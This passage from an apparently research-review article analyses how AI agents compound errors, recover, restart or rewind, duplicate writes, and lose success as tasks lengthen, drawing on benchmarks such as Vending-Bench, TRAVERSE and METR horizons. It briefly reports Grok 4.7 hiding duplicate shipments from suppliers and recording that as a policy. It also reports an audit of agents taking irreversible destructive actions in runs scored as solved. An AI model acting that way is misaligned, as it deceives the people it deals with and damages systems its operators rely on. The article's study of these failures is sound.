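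An o3-mini run began with the same misreading, but the model then started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't execute. It repeated almost the same sentence for the rest of the run, about 1,300 messages. The model seems to have been copying its earlier sentences, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test whether removing them would have stopped the repetition. Models rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash did once, after hundreds of unproductive messages, when it noticed the date on a delivery email.

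Vending-Bench tested whether a full context explained the derailments by comparing the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, which the paper takes as evidence against that explanation. But the figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to about 0.81 without it. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full memories cause failures, since a model that does more each day both fills its memory and uses up its messages in fewer days.

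On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled and o3-mini 34 days after, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. The memory having just filled therefore can't be the general reason that models stop selling. Lost information could still contribute, because once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, possibly the email about an order. But in a test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one.

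Newer models have largely overcome these breakdowns. Andon Labs now marks the original benchmark as deprecated. In its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a full simulated year, over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It has to cope with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but has better tools for notes and reminders. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

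Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Models' shortfall against this figure is weak evidence of compounding errors, because scores also depend on finding and negotiating good prices. An agent's notes can still carry a bad decision forward. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy for later steps.

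### One early mistake or gradual drift?

Researchers disagree about whether a failed run usually results from one early mistake or from gradual drift. Wang and colleagues' median of 0.18 supports the early-mistake explanation, as do Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. Lee's tool-use runs support gradual drift, since successful and failed runs looked alike at the halfway point and clearly differed only at the end.

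The annotators recorded when the earliest relevant error occurred in each failed run, while Lee scored only which tools a run had used. A run can therefore have an early error and still look normal by Lee's measure for a long time. For example, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder wrote its pages much as a successful agent would, and a score based on tools can't detect the wrong location.

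Reading runs backwards from the failure has the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues' protocol requires each failure to be traced to a single earliest fault, so even a run that went wrong gradually gets a definite starting point, probably an early one. Their records are consistent with both gradual failure and failure from a single early fault. Claude marked drift (growing distance from a goal or plan) in 36 of the 95 runs, and in at least 15 of those the agent also reused wrong information.

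When the first error occurs also depends on the kind of work. In the failed software runs of TRAVERSE, it came nearly two thirds of the way through on average, so early first errors are not a general rule, even when people label the errors.

Rerunning the agents could show whether, for a given set of tasks, one early mistake decides the outcome or runs drift. A researcher would correct the supposed first mistake, let the agent continue from there, and do the same at later points in the run. If the early mistake is decisive, correcting it should rescue most runs, while correcting a later step should rescue few. If runs drift, no single correction should help much. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun their agents, but about a third of their runs had a second, unrelated fault, so correcting the first might not have been enough to rescue those runs.

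## When does an agent recover within the same episode?

An early mistake decides the outcome of a run only if the agent fails to repair it. Pólya's urn is a poor model of repair because balls added to it are never removed. A Markov chain is a better model. It describes a process that moves between a few states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

### A chain with two states

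The simplest Markov chain for an agent has two states, correct step and wrong step. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the error rate was 0.030 after a correct step and 0.404 after a wrong one. The chain therefore moves from correct to wrong with probability a = 0.030 and from wrong to correct with probability b = 1 − 0.404 = 0.596.

In the long run, moves in the two directions have to balance. If π is the share of wrong steps, then (1 − π)a = πb, which gives

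π = a / (a + b) = 0.030 / 0.626 = 4.8%.

A streak of errors ends at each step with probability b, so it lasts 1/b steps on average, or about 1.7. The observed share of wrong steps was 4.3%, close to the model's prediction. This match isn't evidence for the model, because error streaks begin about as often as they end in any long record, whatever causes them.

The chain differs from the urn in how long an error matters. If you know only that a certain step was wrong, the chance of an error k steps later is

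π + (1 − π)(1 − a − b)^k.

Here 1 − a − b is 0.374, so nearly two thirds of the remaining excess risk disappears with each step. An urn fitted to the same two rates never forgets:

| Steps after an error | Chance of an error, Markov chain | Chance of an error, Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 40.4% |

The share of error-free runs gives a rough test of both models. The urn model predicted too high a share. For runs of average length, the chain model predicts too low a share, at 40% in software and 18% in computer use, compared with actual shares of 54% and 55%. The actual pattern seems to fall between the two models, as we would expect if errors had short-lived effects and runs also differed in quality from the start.

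### Damage that outlasts the wrong step

A more basic weakness of the two-state chain is that it treats any correct step as a return to normal. By that standard, agents in the software runs recovered from 60% of errors at the next step, whether or not the damage remained.

A chain with three states can follow the condition of the run instead. A run is clean if it holds no unrepaired error, contaminated if it holds one but could still succeed, and failed if the damage is beyond repair. Let e be the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated at a given step, r the chance that a contaminated run recovers, and q the chance that it fails. The transition matrix is then:

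| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − e | e | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − q | q |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising this matrix to the 100th power gives the chance of each state after 100 steps. Suppose that e = 0.03 and q = 0.05. These values are illustrations, not measurements. The recovery rate then makes a large difference to how many runs survive, meaning that they haven't failed irreversibly:

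| Recovery rate per step, r | Contaminations that end in failure | Runs that survive 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 77% |

A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability q/(q + r). At r = 0.05, half of all contaminations are harmless in the end. Halving the error rate without any recovery would have almost the same effect and would also raise survival to 31%. A run that survives can still contain an error that could spoil the result. At r = 0.25, about 58% of runs are clean at step 100, while 6% still contain such an error.

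In experiments, r varies with how long a run has been contaminated and with the type of error. The model keeps r constant, so in the model a contaminated run is as likely to recover after fifty steps as after one, and a wrong plan is as easy to repair as a mistyped command.

### Recovery in real runs

In TRAVERSE, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, which here means tasks in a terminal. The overall rate mostly reflects the mix of runs, since about three quarters of these runs were computer use. If each run had only one error and enough time to resolve it, r would be about 2.6 times q in software engineering and about a quarter of q in computer use.

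The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied on the same terminal benchmark did slightly better. They recovered in about 27% of the runs that contained an error, assuming every failed run contained one. However, that study defines errors more broadly and includes minor ones that are easier to recover from.

Agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their first mistake. A language model read their later reasoning and found no acknowledgement of that mistake in 38.5% of runs. In software engineering, agents solved the task 76% of the time both when they had noticed and when they hadn't. (The overall rate was 72%, so the comparison must leave out some runs.) In computer use, they solved it 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they hadn't. Noticing could still help, because agents may be more likely to notice mistakes that keep causing trouble, and those could be the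 hardest to repair.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the domains to feedback from the environment. A failing test reveals a fault that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. An agent can therefore fix its own mistake by editing the code until the test passes, without recognising that it made a mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

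The explanation is plausible but untested. Terminals also print error messages, and agents can write their own tests there. The terminal tasks may also have been harder. Isolating the role of feedback would require giving agents the same tasks with and without it. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as "directional".

### A formula for recovery from tool failures

Some errors, such as a tool call that returns an error or a malformed reply, give the agent immediate feedback. In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) propose measuring how well agents cope with these errors by expected recovery regret (ERR), which is how much more loss an agent accumulates than the best possible policy would under the same failures. Each step with an unresolved failure adds 1 to the loss, tokens add a small amount, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

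Nobody knows the best possible policy, so they predict the regret from an efficiency score:

ES = RR / (1 + 0.5C) and ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × (1 − ES).

RR is the share of runs that succeed, and C is the cost of a run as a fraction of the highest cost observed. The factor of 10 is the total weight of an endless series of steps that each count 0.9 times as much as the one before.

The formula was tested on four tool-use benchmarks with open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Without a recovery method, agents succeeded in 38.2% of runs and had an efficiency score of 0.312, for which the formula predicts a regret of 6.88. The observed regret was 7.17. With the best recovery method, which trains the model on corrected failures and shows it similar past cases, success rose to 94.7%. The predicted regret was then 1.86, and the observed regret was 1.87.

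This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both sides of the formula depend on the same failures and costs. The researchers also measured regret against the best method they tested, and they concede that this shared reference could explain some of the fit. By that definition, the best method should have a regret of zero, but the lowest value they report is 1.87. Either a better method is missing from the results or the figures use a different definition.

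Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also limit the formula to cases where tools fail in the same way throughout a run, retries use appreciable resources, and recovery leaves no lasting changes in memory or context. The last condition excludes most error cascades. The formula may therefore summarize how agents handle brief tool faults, but the success rates behind it are more informative. They show that agents can recover from most such faults with a suitable method.

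### Taking over after a delay

Errors without an error message are much harder to repair, especially after a delay. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, studied this with agents that operate a desktop through screenshots. They took failed runs, found the decisive mistake in each, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. They then replayed the run up to a point between zero and five steps after the mistake and let an agent take over, with the earlier actions as its history. The table shows how often agents completed the task, and how often they recognised the error immediately after taking over:

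| Agent | 0 steps later | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |

A falling success rate can fit the three-state chain, since some runs may have passed the point of no return before the agent took over. But with a constant q, each step of delay would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes. Qwen3-VL-Plus instead lost 16% of its successes with the first step of delay and only about 5% per step between the third and the fifth. A mixture of errors would produce this pattern if some became hard to repair almost immediately and others stayed repairable for longer.

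The table also supports the finding that noticing an error isn't enough to recover from it. Jedi-7B is a small model that locates items on the screen. Adding it to GPT-5.1 more than doubled recovery, although the pair recognised errors no more often than GPT-5.1 alone. Some agents can evidently work out how to fix a mistake but can't carry out the fix.

### Knowing that, knowing where, and repairing

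*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026; since retitled *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*) extended the delay to 25 steps and used longer tasks that span several applications. Six agents each resumed their own failed runs, from 2,250 saved states in total. The typical error in these runs did not become visible until 17 steps after the agent made it.

Each agent continued from the same states without a hint, with a warning that an error had occurred, and with the location of the error. Because the states were identical, differences between the columns show what the information contributed:

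| Agent | Saved states | Recovered without a hint | With a warning | With the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Three smaller models | 1,867 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

For the three strongest agents, a warning helped somewhat, and being told where the error was helped more. Even with the location, they still failed from well over half of the states. Some of these failures may have been unrelated to repairing the error, since every state came from a task that the agent had already failed once.

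Which hint helped depended on the type of error. When agents took over immediately, 33 of their 48 unaided recoveries were from slips in execution, such as a wrong click, and hints added no more of these. The warning added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from misread information. Giving the error's location added another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error unaided, probably because a bad plan leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong. Even with the location, agents recovered from only 2 of 86 errors about when to stop, such as wrongly believing that the task was complete.

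In 1,539 of the saved states, the error was in an application that the agent had since left. Unaided agents went back to that application in 33% of runs from these states and patched the later results in the rest. A warning raised the share that went back to 39%, and telling agents the error's location raised it to 93%. But with or without a hint, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs in which they went back.

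Twenty-five steps after the error, no agent recovered without a hint. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so they could no longer see the one that showed the error. Hu and colleagues consider this a main reason for the drop, because recovery had declined only gradually up to 20 steps. The five extra steps also gave the damage more time to spread. The samples are small, however. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed 139 states across all six delays, so its 18% recovery rate at 20 steps can only represent a handful of runs.

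### Going back to an earlier state

Agents can repair a mistake by undoing it or by working forward from the damaged state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested only undoing. The researchers stopped successful runs partway, let a model push the agent off course, and gave the agent up to ten steps to return to the earlier state. A recovery counted only if the screen matched and the remaining actions of the original run completed the task when replayed. The replay was needed because a hidden setting could differ even when the screen matched.

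Agents rarely restored the earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so in less than 1% of cases. When the researchers asked agents to go back and showed them the target screen, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. This suggests that agents could sometimes undo mistakes but seldom did so unprompted. The unprompted test is strict, though, because an agent may fix a mistake without restoring the earlier state, for example by typing the right value over a wrong one.

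Improving agents' ability to undo actions brought at most small gains on whole tasks. With a recovery procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Bang and colleagues conclude that poor attempts at recovery can derail a run. In one example, an agent only partly restored the earlier state, then acted as if a font menu were still open. This explanation is credible, but each score comes from two repetitions that differed by about as much as the reported effects.

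Restoring an agent exactly to an earlier state often isn't enough for it to recover. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, they attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again.

### Recovery as a separate skill

An agent's success on fresh tasks is a poor guide to how well it recovers. In *Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents started terminal tasks with the history and files of a failed run. GPT-5 did comparatively badly from a clean start but much better when it had to recover. On a separate desktop benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 solved 69% and 67% of tasks from a clean start, but in the study by Hu and colleagues, Opus recovered from its own failures about twice as often as Kimi-K3 did.

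Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful repairs of real agent failures. The model had produced 78% of these repairs with hints, which the researchers removed from the training examples. The model's unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%, whereas training on the same amount of error-free work left it at 0.35%. The trained model still never recovered when it took control 20 or more steps after the error.

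## When is it better to restart than to continue?

When an agent gets stuck, it can keep working in the same run, or the harness can end the run and start another. A restart clears false beliefs and failed calls from the context, but it also discards whatever the agent got right. The choice depends largely on how much harm the old context does, which is hard to judge from success rates alone.

### A model of contaminated retries

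*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) treats a task as a chain of T tool calls that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure rate per call to ε₁. Every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T.

All K attempts fail only if the first one fails, which has probability 1 − p₀, and each of the other K − 1 fails too, with probability 1 − p₁ each. The chance of success within K attempts is therefore

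1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

If the harness clears the context before each attempt, every attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. Suppose p₀ is 50% and the success rate drops to p₁ = 20% when the context contains a failed attempt. Five attempts in one context then have an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with 97% if the context is cleared before each attempt.

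Clean restarts are always better in this model, but only because Yang assumes that a failed attempt does nothing but harm and that the agent learns nothing from it and keeps no partial work. Yang also counts attempts instead of steps, although finishing a nearly complete job may take far fewer steps than starting over.

Yang also derives an optimal number of calls per attempt for a fixed budget. This result doesn't follow from the success formula and shouldn't guide design. Its proof replaces the chance of failure, (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1), with (1 − ε₀)^T × (1 − ε₁)^K, which is a product of chances that calls succeed. Under the success formula, fewer calls per attempt are always better, because each attempt is more likely to succeed and the budget allows more attempts.

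### Two numbers that several models fit

Yang's evidence comes from Verdent, a commercial coding agent that solved 76.1% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Setting p₀ to 0.761 gives a p₁ of 0.113. If each attempt takes eight calls, as Yang assumes, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

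The model reproduces both success rates almost exactly, but any model with two free parameters can be made to match two numbers. Suppose instead that no attempt affects another and that tasks differ in difficulty. The agent always solves 69.3% of them, solves another 13.6% half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. This gives the same two success rates:

| Attempts allowed | Independent, equal tasks | Yang's model | Unequal tasks, no contamination |
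|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 82.9% |

Three attempts are too few to tell the two explanations apart, but ten would be enough, because success keeps rising in Yang's model and levels off if some tasks are simply too hard.

Yang's own comparison favours differences in task difficulty over contamination as the explanation for Verdent's shortfall. Two other systems, USEagent and OpenHands, start every attempt afresh, so no earlier attempt can contaminate a later one. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independence predicts 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against a prediction of 79.0%. These shortfalls of 37 and 35 points are about twice Verdent's 17, though over five attempts instead of three. Yang attributes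 them to differences in difficulty and leaves them outside the model, but Verdent's tasks differ in difficulty too. Fitting Yang's formula to USEagent's figures, again with eight calls, would imply that contamination had doubled the errors per call, even though USEagent's attempts share no context.

It isn't clear that Verdent's attempts shared a context. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't mention keeping the context between them. 76.1% of 500 is 380.5 tasks, so the figure probably averages several runs, which would be natural if the attempts were separate. The controlled experiments on self-conditioning are still good evidence that bad context does harm, but the sevenfold figure doesn't add to that evidence.

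### Telling a model to start afresh

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether a user or harness can get the benefits of a restart by telling the model to disregard what came before. It used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets. In each dialogue, a user argued for the same wrong answer with growing insistence, and the model replied between the user's messages. The model then answered again after some form of reset.

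The measure of lasting damage is the probability of the wrong answer w after the reset, minus its probability in a dialogue without any pressure:

Δ = P(w | after reset) − P(w | clean context).

For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many fields, the probability of the wrong answer was 9% in a clean context, 92% under pressure and 75% after an instruction to ignore the pressure. In other cases, much less of the effect remained after the instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions, the probability fell from 93% to 11%, close to the 10% measured in a clean context.

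Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a dataset only if Δ was at most 0.025 in size and four other measures, including accuracy, were also near their clean values. There were 14 pairs of model and dataset:

| What happened before the final answer | Pairs that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user told the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user withdrew the false claim | 2 |
| A system message warned about the pressure | 2 |
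| The model had to verify its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the dialogue | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaced the dialogue | 12 |
| The harness removed the dialogue | 14 |

The result in the last row is nearly true by definition, because removing the dialogue restores the clean context. The rows above it are more informative. In five badly affected pairs, dropping only the most insistent turn reduced the average Δ from 0.46 to 0.41, and Δ reached zero only when all the pressure was removed. A reset instruction only adds text to a context that still contains the false claim.

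Adding evidence also worked, without deleting anything. Accuracy was 37% after an ordinary reset and 93% when the context included a block of trusted facts. But Shnaidman wrote that block from the benchmark's answers, so 93% is an upper limit on what adding evidence could achieve.

The experiment only loosely resembles real agent work. The models were small and the errors came from a user. The dialogue also contained the model's own wrong replies, so either source could have caused the damage. The practical distinction still applies to agents, because a harness that appends "start again" to a long failed run leaves the earlier errors in the context and so hasn't restarted it.

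### What a restart should keep

Two studies from August 2026 restarted agents and measured what happened, whereas Lee simulated a monitor for tool-use runs. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small monitor with 0.6 billion parameters, which reads the task and the agent's eight latest steps and stops runs it predicts will fail. The researchers set its threshold so that it would also stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

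Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks without the monitor and 66.8% with a cold restart after each alarm. Restarting with a clean context therefore gained almost nothing overall. False alarms put about 17 percentage points of success at risk, and the restarts had to recover all of that before they could improve the overall rate.

Restarting helped once the new run had access to the agent's earlier work. It began without the old conversation, but could inspect the interrupted run's code changes and choose whether to apply them. Success rose to 71.8%. Wang, Lyu and colleagues had first tried passing on a written summary, but it led the new run to follow the old run's faulty reasoning. Shnaidman's neutral summaries worked better, probably because they left out the argument for the wrong answer. With a stricter threshold that stopped only a tenth of the good runs, three open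 models gained 3 to 4 points and used 21% to 37% more tokens.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a partial restart. Its harness saves the context and working files before each decision. An agent that judges itself stuck picks an earlier point, writes a note on what went wrong, and resumes from there with the note in its context.

In one task, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed. The agent fixed the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new malformed files that didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of 10 requirements. Restarting brought back the files but lost the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. An agent that could rewind went back to just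 before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and met all 10.

On 82 engineering assignments with GPT-5.4, the full method raised success from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| What the rewind restored | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with notes on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without notes | 51.2% |
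| Context only, with notes | 43.9% |
| Nothing (the agent continued) | 62.2% |

Rewinding the context without repairing the damaged files was worse than not rewinding. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar result when they cleaned an agent's history but left the wrong value in its grid. Rewinding without notes was also worse than continuing, probably because greedy decoding led the agents to repeat their decisions, as it did when a harness deleted failed tool calls.

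These assignments suit rewinding unusually well. They come from Zhuang and colleagues' own benchmark, where many routine operations destroy something that a later requirement needs. The agent also learned after every submission which requirement it had failed first, and few agents in real use have such a checker. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, continuing solved 78.7%, restarting with notes 70.8% and rewinding 83.1%. Rewinding therefore solved four more tasks than continuing, and restarting solved seven fewer. None of the methods had a limit on steps or tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which works best under a given limit.

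### Choosing among separate runs

A harness can also make several complete attempts from the start and keep the best. Its success rate can't exceed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. How close it gets depends on the verifier, the program that chooses which attempt to keep.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of their labelled runs, first using written analyses of each step and then rewards for judging steps correctly. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from approving everything. Averaging the share of correct steps approved and the share of errors caught would give half marks to a verifier that approved every step. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, so approving every step in a failed run earned no reward for the step judgments. To choose among attempts, Scout estimates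 the probability that each one is correct, and the harness keeps the attempt with the highest estimate.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Scout to choose among five attempts per task raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Much larger models were worse verifiers. The rate was 84.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, slightly below that of a single attempt. Scout also raised the rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% to 78.0%, with about three attempts per task, and on BixBench from 50.1% to 53.2%, with 16 attempts per task. Scout's training did not include BixBench's science tasks.

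The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing, because all five attempts came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The gain is seven or eight more tasks out of 89, and most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because Kwok, Li and colleagues drew the attempts from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while 75.6% is the rate for Opus 4.6 alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash, another model in the same comparison, scored 76.8% with a single attempt, and the gain over that is about one point. On BixBench, three points is a small gain for sixteen attempts.

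Separate attempts avoid contamination completely if each has its own copy of the files, but they can still cause harm. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs and found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Depending on which model judged the audit, between 3 and 14 runs scored as solved had permanently destroyed something. A verifier that checks only for success could select one of these runs.

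### Writes that outlive the run

Neither a restart nor a rewind can unsend an email. AgentRewind restores only the working directory. If an agent charges a customer before its run restarts, the new run may charge the customer again.

The danger is greatest when the agent doesn't know whether an action took effect. Li (2026) studied this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* using LIMBO, a set of six simulated services in which requests can get lost, arrive late or arrive twice. Agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. When a write (an action that changes something in a service) took effect but its confirmation got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way as they checked, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the agents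 got no error message that would give them a reason to check, and the rate was 74%.

Better checking can't solve the problem of late requests, as Li proves by comparing two cases. In both, a write request times out, but in the first it never takes effect and in the second it takes effect much later. Until then, the agent observes the same things in both cases. An agent that completes the task in the first case must at some point send the request again. It will do the same in the second case, and the write will happen twice.

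Waiting helps only if the agent knows how late a request can be. When delays were always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of episodes, which took 50 minutes on average. When the harness automatically attached an identifier to each request, the agent got the right result in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

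Clearing the context can defeat this protection, because the agent then has no record of the original identifier. In LIMBO, none of the 432 late writes that agents retried with the original identifier produced a duplicate, but both of the writes they retried with a new identifier did. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment called Rubicon, in which agents recovering from a crash made up a new identifier in 29 of 66 cases. Rubicon's remedy is to have the runtime, the software that executes the agent, manage the identifier, so that it survives even if the context is lost.

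When the fault occurs matters as much as how the agent responds. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran the same workflows with and without a fault and counted how often agents that could do the task normally still finished it correctly. The table covers four workflows with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Response to the fault | Fault before the write | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
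|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying is safe if the failure happens before the write, and no other approach does better. When the failure happened partway through the write, retrying never worked, because the first attempt had left something behind, such as a lock file or half of a database change. Checking first helped in only one of the four workflows, where the agent could see what already existed and continue from there.

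The identifiers did little here because most services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made every service in their 12 test workflows act on them, the rate of correct recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%.

UndoBench's agents duplicated far more writes after a lost confirmation than LIMBO's strongest models did, probably mainly because UndoBench's harness automatically resent failed calls before the model could check whether the write had gone through. Li found the same danger in LIMBO, where automatic retries cut the share of episodes with every write done exactly once from 72% to 50%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports fewer duplicates when the harness must check the service's state before retrying.

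### When each choice wins

Whether to restart depends mostly on how likely the current run is to succeed and how likely a fresh run would be to succeed on a task where this one got stuck. People tend to use the agent's average success rate for the second, which is far too optimistic. In the example with unequal tasks, the average was 76%, but a fresh attempt after one failure succeeded only 14% of the time, even though nothing carried over from the failed attempt.

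Continuing is better when the environment shows what is wrong and most of the work is sound. Agents in TRAVERSE usually solved software tasks despite a mistake, so one error is a poor reason to restart a coding agent. They seldom solved terminal tasks after a mistake, so restarting loses less there, though some of those tasks may be just as hard the second time. An agent that doesn't know whether a write succeeded should also keep its record, at least until it finds out or the harness has safely stored the identifier.

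A clean restart is better than continuing when the agent keeps acting on a false belief or bad plan, there is little finished work to lose, and the harness can reset the files as well as the context. Something must also make the new run go differently, such as random sampling or a short factual note about what failed. If the agent did good work before the damage, rewinding to just before the damage is better than restarting or continuing, but this requires something to recognise that the run is stuck and a harness that can undo the damage.

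Running a task several times separately is worthwhile when the attempts vary, each has its own sandbox, and the verifier picks a good run more often than chance would. The harness should then apply only the chosen run's changes to the real system. Otherwise, if the task includes sending an invoice, five attempts that each send it will send it five times.

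## How does the chance of success fall as tasks get longer?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents' success depends on task length. It defines length by how long a task takes a skilled person. In METR's data, the risk of failure per minute of work seems to fall as tasks get longer, though you might expect it to rise if errors make further errors more likely.

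### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times. If t is the human time for a task, METR assumes that the model succeeds with probability

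1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length.

In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

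The doubling time of the horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

### A half-life for agents

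Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, given that it hasn't failed yet. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is its half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This is the p^N baseline with task length measured in minutes instead of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

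Setting S(t) = p gives the horizon for any required success rate:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

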